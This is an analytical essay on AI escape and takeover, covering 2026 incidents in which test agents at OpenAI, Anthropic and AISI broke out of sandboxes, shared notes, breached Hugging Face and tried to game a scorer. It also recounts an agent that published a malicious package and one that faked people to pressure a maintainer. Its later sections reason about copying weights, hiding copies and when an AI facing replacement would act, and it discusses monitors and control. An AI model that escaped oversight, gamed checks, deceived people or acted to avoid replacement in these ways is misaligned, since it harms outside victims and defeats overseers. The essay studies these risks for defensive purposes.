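An agent that reaches the internet or attacks another company still runs on its developer's chips, so the developer can switch it off. It may leave behind a program, a file or a stolen password, but none of these can decide what to do next. Once a copy of the weights is running on suitable chips elsewhere, the developer can no longer stop that copy by shutting down its own systems.

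An agent that escapes its sandbox onto the internet does not necessarily get closer to its own weights, because the sandbox where it runs commands is usually separate from the machines that hold the model. To reach the weights, it may still have to break into the developer's most protected systems.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that each require a working attack on a flaw in a program. OpenAI was running the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software through an internal service called Artifactory.

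As OpenAI recounts in its technical report, the attempts to get past this barrier began during training in the spring.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to get online and failed | – |
| 12–13 May | Several began leaving each other notes on Artifactory | – |
| 26 May | Some got online, partly with help from the notes | A team noticed notes and forbidden internet access at about this time |
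| 26 June | Some gained administrator rights over Artifactory | – |
| 27 June | Some scanned the internal network | Staff investigated an alert and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy use made Artifactory crash | Staff took the service offline and cancelled the agents' passwords |
| 6 July | Three attempts to get online failed | Staff started a rebuilt service |
| 7 July | – | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
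| 8 July | Some got online again and started new notes | – |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds took part in breaking into Hugging Face | – |
| 19 July | Some gained high-level access to OpenAI's research systems | Staff investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 23–25 July | – | OpenAI shut down the research model and locked its weights away |

The 8 May agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent's attempt to get online failed but left a file on Artifactory. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem used Artifactory to post a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Agents in other sandboxes came across such notes and added their own.

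By 27 June, staff had worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other machines, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and responders found that somebody had created an unauthorised permanent account on it. The repairs closed the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and the new service started without the old notes. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found other ways to get online and leave notes.

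On 10 July an agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face login details that other people had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them for the other agents. From 11 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one part to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

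Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They linked the tests to the break-in on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files.

### How one attempt helped the next

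Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board, but hundreds of agents could use a discovery made by one.

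Some agents were also willing to fail so that others could learn. For example, an agent might try to take down the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If this didn't work, the agent would almost certainly fail its own task. A few agents looked for others that had little of their computing allowance left and pressed them to run such experiments. The group could therefore repeat a step that each agent could try only once.

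Training gave the agents another way to learn from earlier attempts. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when agents could leave notes and get online through Artifactory. Some of the cheating in training earned reward, which reinforced it. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as the run went on. The July agents had no access to the old notes, but they came from a model whose training had included earlier attempts.

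The agents were much better at sharing discoveries than at checking whether they needed them. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. But they thought the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they did not rely on this method. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by handing in the answer. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI (2026) at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the test solutions.

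The details may not be fully reliable. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 long transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them. They also found that agents had falsified actions or results in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published review, but the investigators say they disclose any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

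### Noticing an attempt and stopping it

OpenAI staff noticed something wrong at least four times, in late May and on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. What they noticed on 5 July led to a two-day interruption, but only what they noticed on 19 July ended the series. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response.

The stopping chance is the chance that somebody notices a failed attempt, multiplied by the chance that they then end all further attempts. Suppose that staff notice one failure in 100 (an invented figure) and that one discovery in four leads to a shutdown, which is a very rough estimate from the four occasions. The stopping chance is then 0.25%, and an agent whose attempts succeed 1% of the time would have an 80% chance of eventually getting out. If every discovery led to a shutdown, the agent's chance would fall to 50%, even if staff still noticed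 only one failure in 100.

One series of events is too little evidence to estimate these chances for other companies, or for OpenAI now. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

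### What the incident does not show

OpenAI's report describes no copying of weights, even though agents had administrator rights over part of the research systems on 19 July. The agents worked outside OpenAI, but the models ran on OpenAI's systems. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. If the coordinators had been running on copied weights elsewhere, ending the runs at OpenAI would not have stopped them.

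Ending a run did not erase all of the agents' progress. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code from the earlier attack in Artifactory's storage and used them to regain administrator rights.

OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for the test to measure the most that the models could do. In its later experiments, giving agents the instructions and software that customers use cut their tendency to attack out-of-bounds systems by more than a factor of 100. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent with a solvable task and the usual safeguards would have had less reason to look for a way out and would have faced more obstacles.

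Finally, the agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were trying to get free of OpenAI, so the incident is hard to apply to an agent that is trying to escape. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic scorer. If an agent were hiding from people, its failures might be less visible. On the other hand, the staff who let the run continue on 27 June were dealing with a cybersecurity test that had exceeded its limits. They would probably have reacted more strongly to an agent caught sending out its own weights.

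### The incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs. AISI had its own incident later in July. The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases show three different ways an agent can end up on the internet.

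| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents got online | They broke through the restrictions | A wrong setting left the connection open | AISI gave them access |
| Runs involved | About 700 agents in the attack | 7 runs, each a single agent | 10 of 122 runs |
| Targets outside | Hugging Face and accounts on other services | Real organisations in four incidents | An open-source project and people connected with it |
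| Time before the tester noticed | About eight days after the break-in began | Up to about seven months | About three days |

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Two of them kept going after failed attempts and eventually succeeded. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package on a public site. This required an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, all of which failed, then went back and found a free email service that the site accepted. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. In another case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one.

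The victims did not stop the break-ins either, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed them. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found only in August and reported in a later assessment. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

That assessment also corrected Anthropic's first explanation. The company had said the incidents were closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to think their targets were part of the exercise. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If an agent can persuade itself that nothing around it is real, it has little reason to be careful about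 failed attempts and will make more of them.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Agents in two unconnected tests, at OpenAI and AISI, thus passed on their progress through notes, while each agent in the four Anthropic incidents worked alone.

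AISI says this was "not a case of a model escaping", because it had deliberately allowed internet access and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Anthropic reports that no model copied itself out in the three incidents it described in July.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The total therefore includes incidents that were not escapes.

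### Why weights are harder to copy

An agent can reach the internet with a single short request, but a large model's weights are an enormous file. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their leading models, but as a rough guide, Kimi K3's weights are 1,560 GB. That is about 2,100 times the size of the largest download with a stated size in OpenAI's report, a private file of 731 MB.

This makes limits on outgoing data a useful defence. As an example with invented rates and risks, suppose an agent could send out 10 GB a day without standing out from ordinary traffic. Copying Kimi K3 would take 156 days. With a 1% chance of being noticed each day, the agent would have a 21% chance of finishing. Sending 100 GB a day would shorten the job to 16 days, but would improve the agent's chance of finishing only if the daily risk stayed below about 9%. The agent could also compress the weights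 or copy a smaller model, but the copy would be less capable. Most of a model is probably of little use without the rest, so an agent caught near the end would gain almost nothing from months of copying.

Requiring approval from two people is another obstacle. In May 2025, Anthropic listed this among its measures for protecting model weights, along with limits on outgoing data. If each approver independently let through one in ten well-disguised requests, both would approve one in 100. At least one approver would have read and rejected each of the other 99.

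Anthropic designed these measures mainly against criminals and other human attackers without government backing. An AI agent working inside the company might already have permissions that an outside thief would have to steal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several changes that are also relevant to this problem. Since April, the company has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, including those used by automated processes. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it.

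Monitoring can still fail in ways that affect several safeguards at once. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on its incident records, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. Using several monitors adds less protection if they all depend on the model's explanation.

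Instead of taking its own weights, an agent could rent chips under a false name, start an open-weight model on them and leave it instructions. Air and colleagues' replication tests show that agents can do parts of this. This model would be different from the agent and probably weaker, and it might not pursue the same aims. An agent that is itself an open-weight model does not need to take its weights from the developer's systems, since they are already available to anyone.

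### Score on the five conditions

| Condition | Reaching the internet | Acting on outside systems | Copying the weights out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many targets | One company, but often several routes | Yes | No: one company holds the weights |
| The agent can afford to fail | Yes in the tests of early 2026, less so since | Yes, until somebody traces the attack to the developer | Rarely, since discovery may lead to a shutdown |
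| Failures do not share a cause | Partly: one repair closes a route to every agent | Mostly, but ending the runs stops every attack at once | No: the same limits and staff stand in the way each time |
| Feedback improves the next try | Yes: a page loads or it doesn't | Yes: a password works or it doesn't | Partly: the agent can see how much it has sent, but not who is watching |
| Defenders do not learn faster | They were slower until July, but probably not now | Uncertain | Probably not |

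Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its incident, and that Anthropic paused some of its own for several weeks. Both companies also changed how they monitor tests. An agent that tries to get online at either company in December is therefore more likely to be stopped than the agents in May were, although most of Anthropic's paused training had resumed by the end of August.

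The scores for copying weights are the least certain because none of these accounts describes an agent trying to take its own weights, so the scores come from reasoning about defences. Reaching the internet had also looked close to a one-shot step, with a sealed sandbox, a monitoring team and one company in control, but agents at OpenAI did it in May and again in July.

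## Acting against coordinated opposition

An AI that copied itself out of its developer's systems would still be a long way from taking over. People own the power stations, the networks and nearly all the chips, and they could cut off the AI if they agreed it was dangerous. To gain power that nobody could win back, the AI would eventually have to overcome them, and it probably couldn't hide the attempt.

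In some scenarios, the AI avoids this step. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gains influence by giving good advice, with help from the officials it will displace. But an AI that openly bids for power has less room for failure than at any earlier step.

### Why an open bid is different

An agent looking for money or chips can usually try another company after a failure. Coordinated opposition is more like a single opponent, so an agent that fails against it has nobody else to try.

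Coordinated opponents also adapt. A flaw in a program stays the same while an agent works on it, but governments that had just survived an attempted coup by an AI would change their passwords and disconnect vulnerable systems, so a plan that nearly worked might be useless within days.

A failed bid also reveals the AI's goals. Most failures at the earlier steps have a fairly innocent explanation. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after investigating an alert. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for an AI to seize an army's communications. After such an attempt, people would distrust every copy of the model, including copies that had done nothing, so one failure could end the attempts of all of them.

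The stopping chance for an open bid is therefore high, but how high depends on what the defenders do after a failure.

### What defenders could do after a failed bid

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts the possible responses into three classes. The responses target the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that an AI needs to operate on a large scale.

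| Class | Scale of the response | Measures against a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI systems against it |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting network connections, denying the AI chips, acting jointly with other countries |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Switching off power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

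For accidents, such as trading systems that trigger each other, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset. A hostile AI calls for deliberate escalation instead, in which each measure stays in force until defenders have verified that the threat is gone.

Each class of response does much more damage than the one before. Gruetzemacher suggests that defenders use a class only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the response would. Switching off the electricity could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care, so leaders might hesitate until it was too late. The rule also gives an AI a reason to keep the visible damage just below the level that would justify the next class.

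Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from acting freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. Even a successful shutdown might not be final if it only contains the AI. For example, before its bid for control, an AI could split its weights among thousands of home devices and leave behind a small program to monitor the news. When the program found reports that governments were lifting their restrictions, it would reassemble the AI, which could then try again knowing what had gone wrong the first time.

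The AI's chance of eventual success depends heavily on whether defenders find every hidden copy after containing a failed bid. Suppose, using invented figures, that each bid has a 10% chance of success, that defenders contain 90% of failed bids, and that they then find every copy 80% of the time. Each failed bid then has a 72% chance of ending the AI's attempts, and the AI's chance of eventual success is 13%, little better than with a single try. If defenders find every copy only 20% of the time, the chance that a failed bid ends the attempts falls to 18%, and the AI's chance of eventual success rises to 38%.

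Governments are far from being able to do all this reliably. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Governments and companies had no common list of warning signs, and detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring. The report warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. It recommends agreed criteria for detection, regular exercises, and containment measures that developers can use quickly.

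Some of this work has begun. RAND runs exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play the senior US officials who would advise on an AI crisis. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI in September 2025. But the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that the US government's AI Action Plan left open questions about who had the authority to act. Exercises and guides are also quite weak evidence of how well people would respond to a real attack.

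### How soon defenders would know

Defenders can't coordinate against an AI until they know about it. Stix and colleagues list California's SB 53 among the laws that deal with loss of control. The law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours.

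These limits are long compared with the time an attack can take. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours. If the number of copies of an escaped AI doubled every three days, it would double once within New York's limit and grow 32-fold within California's 15 days.

The time limits also start only when the developer discovers the incident, and Anthropic took up to seven months to notice one of its own incidents. A report to a state office does not by itself warn the other companies that an AI might attack next. But companies can share information sooner than the law requires. Hugging Face announced its break-in three days after locking out the last agents, though it didn't yet know whose agents they were.

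Reporting duties probably matter most before an AI openly tries to take control, when it is still making smaller attempts that only one company has seen. If an AI were attacking the power grid, people would know without a report.

### Humanity's first critical try

People who say there is only one try with advanced AI usually mean humanity's try, not the AI's. They worry that humanity will have to get alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend) right the first time it really matters.

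The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this idea in 2024, using the concept of a decisive strategic advantage. An AI has this advantage if an attempt by it to disempower all humans would succeed. Once it does, people are no longer protected by its inability to take over and are safe only if it chooses not to. The first critical try is the first time they depend on that choice.

Carlsmith points out that a critical try, where failure leaves no chance to learn from the mistake, need not be dangerous. Someone who sips from a newly opened bottle of water would have no such chance if it contained a deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time by practising where less is at stake, as with the moon landing. The argument that critical tries with AI are dangerous therefore also depends on the claim that practice with weaker AIs won't prepare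 people well enough for stronger ones.

It also matters who holds the advantage. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of advantage | Who could take over | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent without help from other AIs | Keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any single agent |
| Coordination | A group of agents that are able to work together | Relying less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and stopping them from communicating secretly |
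| Short-term correlation | A group of agents that all seek power at about the same time, without arranging it | Very little, since cutting their communications is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | A group of agents that seek power separately over a longer period | Noticing and correcting each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure that no single AI ever has a unilateral advantage. But defending against a superhuman hacker may require a superhuman AI. If AIs make up enough of the defence, they may together have a coordination advantage even though no single one could win.

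AIs might not need to plan together. A war or a natural disaster could weaken people's defences and give many AIs a reason to act at once. An open bid for control by one AI could have the same effect if others saw it and joined in, hoping to share the gains. A bid too weak to succeed alone might then succeed with help the AI hadn't arranged.

### Space probes and the limits of practice

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that practice will not be enough. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) He compares the problem to launching a space probe, which nobody can go and repair.

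In November 1982, after the Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent it a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive messages. The engineers had made the software replaceable so that they could fix mistakes, but they had no way to send a correction for this one, and they lost the probe.

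The difficulty with Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, was testing. NASA lost contact with the probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had most likely leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, well-understood physics and test chambers on Earth, but none of its tests reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

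Yudkowsky argues that AI developers are in a worse position than NASA was. They can safely experiment only on AIs that could not take over, and an AI that reasons well knows when it couldn't. Its behavior is then a poor test of what it would do if it could, just as lending somebody ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion. Engineers also understand what happens inside an AI much less well than NASA understood conditions in space.

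Many AI safety researchers accept that there will be a critical try but expect to learn more from earlier failures than Yudkowsky does. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from the failures before it. Christiano expected to learn a lot by trial and error. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has argued that new conditions may resemble earlier ones in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The researcher Sam Marks expects that work with weaker AIs can substantially reduce the risk from stronger ones.

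Yudkowsky's essay claims that earlier failures won't teach enough, not that they teach nothing. The dispute is therefore about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs still holds for stronger ones. The essay gives no way to measure this, as several readers objected. Its examples are also failures picked from a field with many successes, and Viking 1 had landed safely and worked for years before the fatal update. But the comparison leaves out that an AI, unlike a space probe, might work out whether it is being tested and behave better until the test is over, which makes the AI problem harder.

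In a comment on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, treated "first" and "critical" as separate matters of degree. A try is a first try to the extent that it differs from everything before it, and critical to the extent that failure would be unacceptable. Realistic tests can make a later try less of a first, and backup safeguards can make it less critical. Kokotajlo expects several first critical tries, because each new generation of AI may differ from the last. If two of them each had an independent one-in-three chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 56%.

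### The AI's own single try

Much of this reasoning also applies to the AI. An AI making its first open bid for control has never fought an alarmed and united world. It can't rehearse under real conditions, and if it fails, it may not get to use what it has learnt. A reader therefore asked Yudkowsky whether the AI faces the same problem and would probably fail on its first attempt.

One answer draws on the history of war, where both sides often have only one try and one of them still wins. Yudkowsky's essay uses the Maginot Line, a chain of forts built before the Second World War, as an example of a plan that France couldn't revise in time. But the German attack of 1940, which succeeded, was also a gamble that Germany could not easily have repeated. Likewise, an AI could succeed with a flawed plan if its opponents made worse mistakes.

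The weaker side can have a better chance in a single contest than in a series. A chess player with a 40% chance of winning each game, with no draws, has only a 32% chance of winning a best-of-five match. This comparison assumes that both players need the same number of wins. But if the AI needs to win only once, repetition helps it. Five independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give it a 41% chance of at least one success.

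Some readers doubted that the AI would have only one try, because people might not notice a failure. For example, if an AI released a pathogen that turned out to be harmless, people might never connect it to the AI, which could then try something else. One reader guessed that an AI would have between 10 and 1,000 tries. If each try had a 1% chance of success, ten would give the AI about a 10% chance and 1,000 would make success practically certain, so the range is too wide to show how likely the AI would be to succeed. The guess also seems to count hidden attempts, which belong with the earlier steps and are easier to overlook than an open one.

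Another answer was that a superintelligence would not need practice, just as an adult can be confident of winning a single game of chess against a baby. One objection is that chess has fixed rules and an AI can simulate the whole game, whereas nobody can simulate how eight billion frightened people would react. The answer seems right for an AI that is far enough ahead of people, but the first AI to attempt a takeover may be only slightly better than them at some things and worse at others.

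If an AI fails in its single try, humanity has not necessarily succeeded in its own, because both sides can lose. An AI might release a virus that killed most people and then be unable to keep the power stations running without them. Even a clear human victory might not prevent another attempt. Developers might build another AI with the same faults, and it could learn what to avoid from the record of the first attempt.

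### When an AI would act on poor odds

An AI that could wait safely would have little reason to attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success. But it might not be able to wait. Gruetzemacher suggests that a system that knows people will soon replace it may take significant risks.

Suppose that an AI cares only about taking over. Its chance is p if it acts now and q if it waits, and s is the chance that nobody replaces, retrains or stops it in the meantime. Acting now is better if

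p > s × q

For example, suppose an AI's chance of success is 10% if it acts now (p) and 60% if it acts a year later (q). If it has a 50% chance of lasting the year (s), waiting gives it a 30% chance of success, so it should wait. If it has only a 10% chance of lasting, waiting gives it a 6% chance, so it should act now. The two options are equal when s is about 17%. Companies now often replace their leading models within a year, so an AI might well expect its chance of lasting to be lower than that, and would then have reason to act now unless it thought its successor would share its goals. Agent-4 can wait because it is designing its successor, Agent-5.

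Better defences usually make a bid less attractive, and Gruetzemacher hopes they will deter an AI from trying. But an AI that can see new defences coming may be more likely to make a bid before they arrive. If new safeguards will cut q, the chance that a later bid succeeds, from 60% to 15%, the AI with a 50% chance of lasting the year has only a 7.5% chance of success if it waits, compared with 10% if it acts at once. People would still be safer, because they would face a 10% risk instead of the overall 30% risk without the safeguards, but they would have less time to prepare.

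Most AIs would presumably care about something besides taking over, so people could offer them something in return for cooperating. Kokotajlo mentions paying AIs as one way to make failures less catastrophic. Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and continued cooperation is worth b. An AI that could keep cooperating should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is greater than b. If honest cooperation were worth even a fifth as much to the AI as taking over, a 10% chance of success would not be enough to justify an attempt. Such an offer works only if the AI believes that people will keep their promises and wants something that they can give.

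The chance of success an AI waits for before acting also determines how much warning people get. If AIs make bids with a 10% chance of success, nine out of ten first bids will fail, and people will probably notice. If they wait for a 90% chance, only one in ten first bids will fail and give a warning. Impatient AIs therefore provide better evidence, but their repeated bids are still dangerous, since ten independent bids at 10% would have a 65% chance of including at least one success.

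The absence of failed takeover bids is only weakly reassuring, because people would see none whether AIs had no wish to take over or had the wish but were patient. A failed bid by a weak AI would be strong evidence of danger, but it would not show how a stronger AI behaves when it is confident of winning.

Less dramatic warning signs may come first. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven behaviours to watch for, including deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. It proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, level 3 covers consistent patterns across several real deployments, and level 5 means that attempts to correct the AI no longer work.

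The incidents of July 2026 don't fit this scale well. They began in controlled tests, which suggests level 1, but the agents did real damage to other organisations. A scale on which tests count as safely separate from the world could therefore place such an incident too low. A patient AI could also go undetected, because it would try to show none of the seven behaviours until it was ready to act.

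People also have to draw the right conclusion from a warning. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay worried that a series of clumsy failures would convince the public that rogue AIs are harmless, while companies treated each one as an ordinary security problem. Better security would then stop the clumsy AIs without fixing the underlying fault, which would remain in a more capable AI.

### Would defenders act together?

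The argument so far has assumed that defenders cooperate, but how much cooperation they need depends on how far the AI has spread. One company can switch off an AI that runs in a single data centre. If the AI runs on servers in 30 countries, Gruetzemacher notes that no single government can reach them all without violating the sovereignty of the others. Gruetzemacher also expects few cases in between, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many. Defenders may therefore go from needing almost no cooperation to needing a great deal within days.

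Companies in a race, like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, have reasons not to cooperate. Kokotajlo reports that in several war games at the AI Futures Project, the AIs told the heads of their companies that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The company heads overruled them because a rival would otherwise get ahead. The situations were invented, but real executives have a financial incentive to race that the players lacked.

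Rivalry between states could be worse. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that a country approaching superintelligence threatens the power of everyone who is not developing it. The essay discusses a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A government that expected sabotage might hesitate to tell a rival that it had lost control of an AI, since the rival could use the information against it. It might also mistake an attack by the AI for one by the rival.

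As a first step towards dealing with this, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The summit produced no formal agreement on AI, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). As of 12 November, the two governments were still developing the channel, which EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* describes as covering serious incidents with either country's models.

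A working channel could prevent the most dangerous misunderstandings and save hours or days at the start of a crisis. But it would not require either country to shut anything down, and each government would still have to decide what counts as serious. It would also depend on companies telling their own governments first.

Even willing partners can fail to act together. Suppose stopping an AI requires action by a company, its government and a foreign government, and each has an 80% chance of acting in time. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three act in time is only about 51%. A shared alarm would raise this figure, because whatever convinces one would probably convince the others.

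An AI's open attempt to seize power would be about as convincing a warning as there could be. Governments that had ignored years of earlier warnings might cooperate within a day of seeing it. The AI would face divided defenders on its first attempt, but if that failed, any later attempt would have to overcome the opposition the first had created.

### Score on the five conditions

| Condition | United defenders | Divided defenders |
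|---|---|---|
| Many targets | No: there is only one opposition | Partly: an AI stopped in one country may still operate in another |
| The agent can afford to fail | Hardly, unless a hidden copy survives | Sometimes, if it also runs where nobody is looking for it |
| Failures do not share a cause | No: one failure turns people against every copy | Partly: defenders who don't share information may fall for the same method |
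| Feedback improves the next try | Only if a copy survives to use it | Yes, although the AI can't easily tell how much people know |
| Defenders do not learn faster | Probably not: they know what the AI wants and are looking for it | Uncertain: some may explain the attack away or blame a rival |

Of all the steps in the chain, an open bid for control against united defenders comes closest to being one-shot. The main exception is when a hidden copy of the AI survives the response and could try again. The AI might get several tries if the defenders are divided, but each one would give them a stronger reason to unite. These scores are more speculative than those for money or computing power because no AI is known to have made such a bid.

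## How a step changes from one kind to the other

Whether an AI gets a second try at a step depends on circumstances that can change within months, as they did at OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How one try becomes several

A step can be one-shot for each copy of a model but repeatable for the copies as a group. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each copy tries to escape once, and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. If the company ends only the runs that fail, there is a 99% chance that at least one copy escapes. If it suspends the whole model after the first failure, the copies get little more than one attempt in total, unless they all try at once. They could do so without arranging it, like the uncoordinated AIs that Carlsmith describes.

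A shutdown at one company also leaves the models of other companies running. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes breakouts at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Unless Google warned them privately, other developers with the same weakness in their tests had no reason to fix it in the meantime.

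Replacing a model doesn't help if its successor behaves the same way. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's published reports on its models: one for Opus 4.6, seven for Opus 4.7 and 13 for Mythos Preview. The increase may partly reflect fuller reporting, since METR counted only incidents that a company had described in enough detail.

A later model may also be able to read what an earlier one left behind. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Somebody had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, and an agent with internet access could presumably do the same.

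An AI can also try again if nobody notices a failed attempt or acts on it. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that in September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something troubling, such as escaping a sandbox or trying to get around a monitor. Some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, and most are not known to have done any harm. The total is so high partly because companies run so many tests. If 5% of 400,000 runs contained something odd (invented figures), ten people would need about a year to review the 20,000 incidents at an hour each. AI monitors can sort them faster, but if a monitor wrongly passes a failed attempt as harmless, the agent loses nothing by failing.

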